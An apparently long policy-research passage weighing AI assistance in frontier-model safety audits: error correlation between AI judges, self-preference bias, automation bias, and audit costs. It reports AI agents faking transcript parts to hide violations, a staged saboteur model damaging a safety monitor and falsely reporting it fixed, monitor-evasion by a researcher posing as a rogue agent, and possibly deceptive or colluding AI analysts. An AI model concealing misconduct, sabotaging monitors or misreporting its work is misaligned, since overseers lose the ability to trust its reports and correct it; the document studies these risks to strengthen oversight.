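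In scientific peer review, AI sometimes finds problems that people don't look for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Several noted that the AI had opened the code behind a paper and found errors in it. One error, if real, would have invalidated the paper's core data, and the expert commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out". Another expert thought the AI was right about a missing check but couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all the code.

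In a much larger experiment on peer review, organisers offered randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on 20,000 reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of these reviewers revised their text, which grew by 80 words, and that judges found the revised text more informative. The experiment did not measure whether the revised reviews identified more real flaws, which a more informative review need not do.

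The clearest gain from combining people and AI comes from a simpler task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), people and an AI judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate.

| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
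| The same, with people also seeing the evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

The last arrangement made fewer than half as many mistakes as people alone, because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for people. Such results are rare. CriticGPT, a fault-finding model that OpenAI described in 2024, outperformed individual people, but people using it did no better than the model alone.

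Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when shown its verdict, but not when shown search results and quotations. The benefit of seeing this evidence also disappeared as people gained practice. The participants were online workers without specialist training in fact-checking, so experienced auditors might benefit even less.

However, all these reviewers could read everything they were judging. Auditors often can't, so AI may help auditors more than these comparisons suggest.

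### What mammography can and can't show

Medicine has the kind of trial that auditing lacks. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, a system scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists accordingly, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings, with no significant rise in false positives. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Screening found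 80.5% of cancers with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), a difference that the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, treats as statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports smaller increases in detection, of about 4% and 14%, in two other trials that used AI differently.

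Unlike a tumour in a medical scan, an AI model may change its behaviour in response to an audit. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to argue that stronger auditing leads agents that still commit violations to hide them better. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in did this when they faked parts of their transcripts. A checker that catches 90% of today's reward hacking could catch much less once models have learned what it looks for.

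The Swedish researchers could also count the cancers that screening missed, because an undetected cancer usually grows until somebody diagnoses it. A fault that an audit misses in an AI model may never show up, or may show up only after the company has replaced the model.

### The trial that nobody has run

No published study appears to compare whole audits of the same frontier model with and without AI. METR's Hugging Face investigation had no second team doing the same work without AI. Auditing games come closer because the researchers know which problems there are to find. But AuditBench compared tools for an AI agent, and in the sabotage experiment Bowman read transcripts that an agent had produced, so neither can show how well people would have done without AI.

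A fair trial would need a frontier model with planted faults, fault-free copies to reveal false alarms, and two groups of similar audit teams with the same hours and access, where only one group could use AI. If unassisted teams find half of the faults and assisted teams find 70%, researchers would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming each team looked for one fault. With ten unrelated faults per team, they would still need around twenty teams of qualified auditors, ten in each group.

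## Whether an AI analyst can be trusted and whether people catch its errors

Until a trial tests supervised AI assistance in audits, the case for it rests on the assumptions that the AI's errors mostly fall on cases that matter little and that the people in charge notice the rest. An AI analyst can fail by making ordinary mistakes, sharing a blind spot with the model under audit, judging models from its own family too leniently, or deliberately deceiving the auditors. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes, code review and medicine, and very little comes from audits of frontier models.

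### Ordinary mistakes

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge scored the agent's test conversations, and people then read them all. In one batch, the judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects.

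The judge had flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the customer's cart or order confirmation. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use the scores at all. Similarly, in Anthropic's sabotage experiment, the agent's notes on individual transcripts recorded sabotage that its overall report left out. Auditors can check for this problem with little effort by comparing the AI's raw notes with its final report.

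A tendency to pass bad work is harder to fix. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several automatic evaluators with human verdicts on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Asked whether the agent had done the task correctly, the AI judge passed 39.9% of the runs that people had failed, and failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. A tool for finding failures should instead err toward failing good runs. An evaluator that looked at the points where the agent committed to an action agreed with people 18 percentage points more often, so asking a narrower question may help.

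Some disagreements may not be the AI's mistakes. The human labellers also agreed with each other least on whether an agent had followed company policy. Auditors face the same kind of question when they grade transcripts against a developer's safety policy.

### Errors that two reviewers share

A second reviewer is the obvious protection against mistakes, but it helps less if both reviewers fail on the same cases. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, then:

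Share that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16r

The 0.04 is 0.2 × 0.2, the share both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent. The 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, the most that share can increase, which happens when both miss exactly the same 20%. At r = 0.5, both miss the same 12%, three times the share for independent reviewers.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for reviewers with different error rates. It also reports the correlation r for 15 open-weight models that judged whether simple claims were true. When verdicts were read from the models' internal activity, r averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families.

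Commercial models' errors seem to overlap more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of exam questions and 0.38 on a harder set. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

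| Correlation | Share that both miss, if each misses 20% | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Independent errors, for comparison |
| 0.1–0.3 | 6–9% | Human forecasters |
| 0.26 | 8% | Open-weight models from different families |
| 0.36 | 10% | Open-weight models from the same family |
| 0.38–0.46 | 10–11% | Commercial models on exam questions |
| 0.77 | 16% | Three models making forecasts |

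The middle column is only a rough guide, because the last column comes from work unlike auditing and the forecasting figures measure the size of errors instead of counting right and wrong answers. Still, a second AI reader would probably catch about half of the misses, compared with four-fifths if the readers were independent.

Choosing a second reader from another company makes little difference. In Chen's data, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on the mixed questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder ones. By the formula, switching families would reduce joint misses by about one percentage point at most. Gorbett and colleagues counted joint errors directly and found a similarly small difference: two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families 8.9%. Under another way of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from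 different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

When an auditor adds a second model, its accuracy usually matters more than whether it is unrelated to the first. Suppose an auditor whose tool misses 20% of faults can add either a sibling model that also misses 20% or an unrelated model that misses 30%. At the error correlations for open-weight models, the tool and its sibling would both miss the same 10% of faults, while the tool and the unrelated model would both miss the same 11%.

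The same overlap weakens large panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2), and adding similar models could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for unanimous independent judges of the same quality.

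A majority vote among models can discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An audit team should therefore have people read any case that even one model flags, if the team can handle the extra false alarms.

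Shared errors also limit how many false alarms a second checker can remove. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts with 100 bad ones, a correlation of 0.4 between the two checkers' false alarms would leave about 2,150 of them, compared with 250 if they were independent.

Auditors can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about both a claim and its opposite. If two models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one of them. But if the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, there is no contradiction to find. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what both models accepted was false, and contradictions could prove only 2–11% false.

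An AI analyst can share an error with the model it is auditing and so accept that model's mistake as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this when they used models to mark other models' exam answers. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This agreement on wrong answers was greater among more accurate models, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports.

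All of these experiments measure mistakes about facts or reasoning. Auditors also need to know whether related models overlook the same kinds of misconduct. Nobody appears to have measured that, and it could be either more or less common than giving the same wrong answer on an exam.

### Favouring relatives

Developers already use models to help test related models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's complaint that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. Wildeford was also concerned that Claude models did so much of the evaluation. A model that favours related models could give them higher scores even when it detects their faults.

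The average effect is fairly small in the most careful measurement. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open-weight models make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. They compared how the same answers fared with different judges, so that a preference for better answers would not be mistaken for bias. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family. The judges seemed to prefer text they found predictable, which models in the same family tend to write. Swapping the order of the two answers had a much larger effect, changing the winner in 55% of pairs.

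Exact criteria don't remove models' bias towards their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether computer programs would pass specific tests, a question with a definite answer. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and some models showed no bias. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, since the model judged 97% of cases correctly overall. The ratio may also reflect repeated mistakes more than favouritism, because a model that misread a problem when writing the code may misread it again when judging.

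Newer models look better in settings closer to an audit:

- *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, working as coding agents, did not rate their own company's code more favourably.
- In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude models labelled the messages of AI agents. A comparison with other companies' judges suggested that they had been too lenient on one of 52 messages from Claude.
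- Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for two smaller models.

However, telling a model who wrote something may be a poor test of whether it favours its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same action in different ways. Stating that the model had written it made little difference. Models were much more lenient when the action appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work, and most lenient when they had actually just produced it. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted by the researchers. Giving the models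 more time to reason did not reduce the bias.

Auditors can avoid this bias with almost no extra effort by giving the AI analyst each transcript as a document in a new conversation. They should be wary of asking a model at the end of its run whether it did anything wrong.

### Deliberate deception

An AI analyst might also understand what it has read but knowingly misreport it. No published audit appears to have caught one doing this. METR worried about the possibility with GPT-5.6 Sol and noticed no lies, but could not rule them out. In the closest experimental case, which was staged, one of the models that Anthropic had trained as saboteurs damaged a safety monitor and reported that the monitor was fixed.

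Anthropic has said that the weight a staged case deserves as evidence of real risk depends on whether a similar situation could arise in actual use and whether the model would behave the same way there. The first condition is easy to meet, because METR's analyst was reading about what other copies of itself had done. Nobody knows whether the second is met. In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating covers its models in general and is little guide to their honesty as analysts.

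There is therefore only weak evidence for or against deception in review work. More ordinary accuracy tests can't settle the question, because a catch rate from past tests carries over to a new audit only if the analyst treats the new cases as it treated the old ones. A deceptive analyst could be accurate on thousands of routine transcripts and wrong on the few that show misconduct by models in its own family, and its average accuracy would hardly change. It might also recognise the cases that auditors use to test it.

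Auditors could also mistake bias for collusion. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that is lenient toward its own work has much the same effect as one that colludes with its copies, although the causes are probably different. An auditor who found such leniency would have good reason to replace the tool but much less reason to accuse it of scheming.

### Whether supervisors notice

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. It produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

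In the most worrying experiment with experts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and deliberately attached a wrong AI rating to 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the AI rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

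Pathologists in another experiment followed wrong advice less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments in which they estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 assessments (7%) and corrected a mistake in 29. Under time pressure they did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. A likely reason for the lower rate is that the pathologists had to commit to an answer first. However, the tasks also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

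Other research gives some support to that explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is somewhat reassuring about professional auditors. Of 13 studies, nine found automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did their usual kind of work. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the result.

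Auditors have a stake in catching an AI's errors, but checking its claims against a long transcript can be very laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Long, well-written reports may increase over-reliance on an AI analyst. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt that they understood the subject well but learned the least. Explanations can also increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone, such as when the AI quotes the line that proves its point. A persuasive paragraph about an agent's motives doesn't make checking easier in this way.

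An AI analyst can also reach the right verdict but explain it wrongly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly described what would go wrong in faulty programs 95–100% of the time, but identified the type of bug in only 58–71% of cases. A supervisor who found the stated cause wrong might dismiss a real finding.

Most of this research concerns errors of commission, but audit teams have more reason to worry about omissions. If an AI analyst misses 20% of the bad transcripts and people read only what it flags, the team misses at least 20%, however carefully they read. Omissions are also harder to study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its design could not measure them because every participant received a suggestion to accept or reject.

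### Human auditors under the same tests

People also share assumptions. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provided about as much information as four to six independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine AI judges. The comparison is biased in people's favor, because the study treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Colleagues on an audit team, who have the same training and briefings, probably share more assumptions than strangers on the internet do.

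Human verdicts are also noisy. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers in the field to choose the better answer in each pair, then dropped one researcher's choices for poor quality. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs.

People can also misplace their trust in advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A senior auditor's mistaken note could mislead a junior colleague in much the same way, so the case for forming a first opinion alone also applies to teams without AI.

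Human auditors favour their hosts for different reasons, such as friendship or the hope of a job, and they can also lie. Reading transcripts for weeks obviously tires them, though nobody seems to have measured how many problems tired auditors miss. So human and AI reviewers both fail these tests, but probably not on all the same cases. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment suggests this, since people did better than the AI on the sentences it was least sure about. That difference is a better reason to keep people in an audit than any claim that they are better reviewers overall.

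### Exclusion, a different tool or better checking

The risk of deception is the strongest reason to exclude AI from safety audits, but the exclusion can be narrow. Auditors should not let the audited model, or a close relative, make the final judgment on whether that model is trustworthy. Excluding every AI system on these grounds assumes that models from competing companies would hide each other's deception. There is no good evidence for that yet, but it should be tested before anyone relies on AI alone to rule out sabotage.

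Using a model from a different developer also removes most family favouritism. It does less to prevent shared mistakes. For those, the measurements support choosing the most accurate model available and adding people whose errors overlap less with the model's. Avoiding favouritism can conflict with choosing the most accurate model if that model comes from the audited developer. Its accuracy may be worth the small bias when counting how often a coding agent exaggerates, but not when the question is about loyalty.

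Ordinary mistakes and over-reliance call for better checking. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), guidance for Australian financial auditors, recommends training staff in a tool's limits, testing samples of its output, and considering other procedures alongside it in the first year. The experiments with experts give frontier auditors another reason, besides keeping in practice, to grade some transcripts before seeing the AI's verdict.

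Such checks are much better for revealing errors than for correcting them. In the earlier example, where 2% of 100,000 transcripts are bad, the AI misses 200 of the bad ones. People who read 500 of the 93,300 unflagged transcripts will find about one of those 200. That transcript is still valuable if it shows the team a kind of misconduct the AI doesn't recognise, because they can then describe it to the AI and have it reread the whole record, as METR's investigators did after noticing the faked commands.

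## What each kind of audit costs for the assurance it gives

Reading 500 unflagged transcripts to find one that the AI missed would take about 250 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a comparison of people and AI agents reported by the news site The Decoder, finding that transcript would cost $37,500. That money could instead pay for a second AI reader or six weeks of interviews. Supporters of AI assistance say that auditors who exclude it waste money and miss more. Testing that claim requires measuring both cost and detection.

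### What an audit has to pay for

- **Expert hours.** Apollo's planned 4,000 hours at OpenAI would cost $600,000 at METR's rate.
- **Computing.** Any audit that tests a model has to run it, even a human-only audit. AI readers and auditing agents use more computing on top of that.
- **Access.** The developer's staff have to set up accounts, find records and answer questions. Nobody seems to have published what this costs.
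- **Checking AI output.** Reading a thousand pages of AI analysis takes about $5,000 of expert time. Checking one claim against a whole transcript costs $15,000 if the transcript takes 100 hours to read.
- **Clearing false alarms.** Reviewing every flag in the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts would cost about $380,000.
- **Delay.** A developer loses sales while it waits for the auditors.
- **Harm from a missed fault.** Much of this falls on people who had no part in the audit.

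### Cost per percentage point

Suppose a model has a chance p of containing a serious fault, and an audit has a chance d of finding the fault if it exists. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is faulty anyway is:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that the model has a fault and the audit misses it. The denominator is the chance of a clean result, assuming the audit never reports a fault that isn't there. For example, if 100 of 1,000 models are faulty and audits catch half of them, 950 models get a clean result and 50 of those (5.3%) are faulty.

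The cost per unit of assurance is then the cost of the audit divided by the drop from p to this figure. The table uses invented numbers and a p of 10%.

| Audit | Cost | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | $300,000 | 50% | 5.3% | $63,000 |
| Two independent human-only audits | $600,000 | 75% | 2.7% | $82,000 |
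| Supervised AI assistance | $500,000 | 80% | 2.2% | $64,000 |
| Mostly AI agents | $50,000 | 30% | 7.2% | $18,000 |
| Supervised AI assistance, fault concealed from the AI | $500,000 | 30% | 7.2% | $180,000 |
| Human-only, fault concealed from people | $300,000 | 20% | 8.2% | $163,000 |

The single human-only audit and the ordinary assisted audit cost almost the same per point, but the assisted audit leaves less than half as much risk. Two human-only teams would together cost more than the assisted audit and would leave slightly more risk, even on the optimistic assumption that their misses are independent.

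The audit by agents is by far the cheapest per point, but it leaves a 7.2% chance of a fault. It is good value for frequent checks, though a client who needs the risk below 3% will need further auditing.

If the model hides the fault from the AI tool and detection falls to 30%, the assisted audit costs nearly three times as much per point as the human-only audit in the first row. But a model that can fool an AI reader may also fool people. If concealment also cuts the human-only audit's detection rate to 20%, the two audits again cost about the same per point. Which audit is cheaper per point therefore depends on how much better people are than AI at finding concealed faults, which nobody has measured in a frontier audit.

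If people find half of both ordinary and concealed faults, while the AI-assisted audit finds 80% of ordinary faults and 30% of concealed ones, the assisted audit finds more overall as long as fewer than 60% of faults are concealed.

The prior chance, p, matters much less to the choice between human-only and assisted audits. At a p of 1%, the cost per point rises about tenfold for both, to roughly $600,000 for the human-only audit and $630,000 for the assisted one. This is a reason to spend audit money on the riskiest models, whether or not auditors use AI.

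The measure also leaves out how bad the fault would be. In the example, assistance costs an extra $200,000 and raises the chance that the audit finds a fault from 5% to 8%. If finding the fault prevents all the harm, the extra money is worth spending when the harm would exceed about $6.7 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.03). If the developer acts on only half of what auditors find, the threshold doubles to $13.3 million. The Belfer Center's survey found no adequate public response to most of the significant findings, which suggests this adjustment could be large.

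### What people's time costs

Evaluators publish budgets for whole organisations, not for single audits. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a directory of grant-seeking organisations, lists METR's 2025 spending as $8.2 million. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21–50, which implies $160,000–$390,000 per person. At that rate, Apollo's six people would cost $330,000–$780,000 for four months. That range is wide, but it is consistent with the estimate of $600,000.

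The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year, and DSIT, the government department responsible for it, says the institute has tested more than 30 models. Dividing its budget by the number of models tested wouldn't give the price of an audit, because the institute also does research and builds tools for others.

Some parts of an audit need far more people than others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimated the staff needed to audit one high-risk model within the next few years. Standard automated tests would take one to three people one week. Expert probing for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, would take 10–100 people one month, and so would testing for deception and similar tendencies. At $150 an hour, each of the last two tasks would cost between $250,000 and $2.5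 million. The estimates date from early 2024, before tools such as Petri, but they suggest that AI could save the most money on adversarial testing.

People still do some of that testing better than AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors, although they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR found at the time that AI agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Using an agent for the test would have cost less but probably given worse results.

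A little human time can also add a lot to work by agents. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, Bowman took two hours to find the saboteurs that the agent's reports had missed. That time would cost $300 at METR's rate, and it would be well worth $3,000.

Expert time may become more expensive. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that fundraising limits the organisation's recruitment, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

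Delay is harder to price, and auditors today can rarely impose much of it. miclchen infers in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that outside testers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. That was unusually long, since Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders seldom get more than a few weeks and often get only days. A human-only team that can't extend its deadline will examine less, so for now excluding AI would mostly cause audits to detect fewer problems rather than delay launches.

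### What computing costs

Many published prices are for running the model under test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Repeating every test eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. A single benchmark can cost much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

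A high price doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Hugging Face found that on one set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time.

Human-only audits would have to pay for these runs too. AI assistance mainly adds reading and grading. PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, provides an example of grading costs. By Hugging Face's figures, running one agent on all 20 papers costs about $8,000, and having a small AI model grade the results against 8,316 criteria costs another $1,320. If an expert needed five minutes per criterion, grading by hand would take nearly 700 hours and cost about $104,000. Even the more expensive AI grader that Hugging Face mentions would cost less than $17,000.

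METR's Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of model credits to read about 1,300 transcripts twelve times. The same money would pay people to read about 27 of those transcripts once, at 100 hours per transcript. People would understand those 27 better, so this compares coverage, not assurance.

Auditors can also spend too little on computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents could solve about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of the tasks that leading models could complete rose from about two hours of a skilled person's work to 14 hours. An auditor who keeps the lower limit may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it only ran out of tokens. More computing doesn't always help, though. On a set of health questions, every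 model stopped improving within its usual limit.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives another reason to pay for thorough testing of AI capabilities, even though it costs millions of dollars a year. The price of any given level of performance is falling so fast that many users will soon be able to afford what only a well-funded evaluator can elicit today.

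Some proposed savings suit developers better than auditors. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that stops an agent's run once it can predict whether the agent will succeed. Hugging Face discusses another method, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty and cuts costs by a factor of two to three and a half. Both methods largely preserve the ranking of models, but a safety auditor also needs to see rare misconduct. If a run stops halfway, for example, the auditor will not see that the agent would have deleted a log in its last few steps.

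Auditors who want to compare a model with people have to pay people to attempt the same tasks. METR's RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, includes 71 attempts by experts. Each attempt took up to eight hours, so all 71 would cost up to $85,000 at METR's rate. Longer tasks cost more, which may be why METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

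METR compared the cost of human and AI research on speeding up the training of a small language model. It estimated that each 1% speedup took about $2,500 of human labour, then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem. The Decoder reports that the AI models made only small contributions. METR (2026) warns that good human baselines are scarce even for this kind of work. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for auditing, which would be the cost of finding a planted fault with and without AI.

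### What happened in financial auditing

Financial auditors have used AI long enough for researchers to study errors, staff and fees. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used more than 407,000 CVs to work out when US audit offices first hired AI specialists between 2011 and 2019. They compared these offices with offices that had not yet hired any. Offices with specialists were more accurate in warning that a client might go out of business and in judging a client's internal controls. Their clients were also less likely to have to correct serious errors in their accounts later.

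The number of auditors at these offices rose by 4.3%, mostly in junior and middle grades, and Law and Shen found no evidence that audits cost less overall. Earlier research on the 36 largest US firms also found fewer errors, but it linked AI hiring to fees about 2% lower after three years and to fewer junior staff. When Law and Shen tried to replicate the staffing result, they found that it depended on how the analysis controlled for firm size.

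The finding about errors is encouraging for supervised AI assistance because it comes from people and software working together in real audits. Offices that hire AI specialists may be better run in other ways, although Law and Shen tried to account for this using differences in the local supply of AI talent. A bigger problem is that the data end in 2019, before audit firms had today's language models. Researchers could also count some of the auditors' misses because wrong accounts, like missed cancers, tend to come to light later, which many faults in AI models do not. The effect may well be in the same direction in frontier audits, but its size can't be inferred from this study.

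Time saved on one task is a poor guide to savings on a whole audit. Law and Shen cite earlier work in which drones and counting software cut an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. Yet the 11 audit partners they interviewed said that AI had not reduced fees. The partners attributed this to the initial investment, the continuing need to comply with audit standards, and higher pay. Even if AI lets a team auditing a frontier model read transcripts a hundred times faster, the team will still have to negotiate access, interview staff and check its findings.

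### Deeper checks or smaller teams

Clients sometimes insist on a share of the savings from AI. KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on these savings and threatened to find another firm, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). Newser reports that the fee then fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

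So far, AI seems rarely to have brought audit clients lower prices or deeper checks. FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, from a research foundation for financial executives, describes a survey in which fees had not fallen. Many finance chiefs also said that AI had made audits faster, with little change in the insight or challenge auditors offered.

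Cost per point can make a smaller team look like the better choice even when it leaves more risk. Suppose that better tools save $150,000 of expert time in the $500,000 assisted audit. If the firm cuts the team and still finds 80% of faults, the cost per point falls from $64,000 to $45,000, and the chance of a fault after a clean result stays at 2.2%. If the team instead spends the saved time on interviews and unflagged transcripts and finds 90% of faults, the cost per point falls only to $56,000, but the chance of a fault after a clean result halves to 1.1%. A client who sees only a clean opinion can't tell these audits apart and has no reason to pay more for the second.

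Auditors may not always have to choose between saving time and finding more problems, since radiologists using AI in the MASAI trial found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In frontier audits, a fixed window also gives teams a reason to use saved hours for more checking. METR's investigators did this at OpenAI, and even ran sweeps whose results they had no time to use. If audits become routine and firms compete on price, they will probably face more pressure to lower fees, as in the KPMG case.

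### Who pays

Developers already pay for some outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors money or credits for using its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the results. OpenAI doesn't give the amounts. It reviews and approves what the assessors publish.

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and free model use, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donations cover its other costs. Barnes acknowledges that this doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because METR is open to getting up to half of its funding from employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers. Other evaluators also rely on philanthropy to pay for computing. Epoch AI, a research group, received a $600,000 grant for computing in July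 2026.

The companies under audit have far more to spend than their auditors. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest about $400 million a year in evaluation, nearly 50 times what METR spent in 2025. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. In the formula, detection would fall, and the client would have little reason to object.

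They list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes industries, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Stein and colleagues favour a mix of public money and industry fees. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

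Who funds an audit also affects which AI tools the auditors can afford. If METR had bought $400,000 of model use from another company instead of accepting OpenAI's credits, that one investigation would have taken about 5% of a year's spending. The cheapest AI assistance will usually be the least independent as long as developers give away use of their own models and donors have to pay for other companies' models.

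## Rules between a ban and free use

Auditors could avoid that dependence without giving up AI by refusing the developer's free credits. Several other partial rules are possible, and most can be combined. There is little evidence from real audits for any of them, so the case for each depends mostly on how AI tools and their users have performed in other settings.

### Another developer's model

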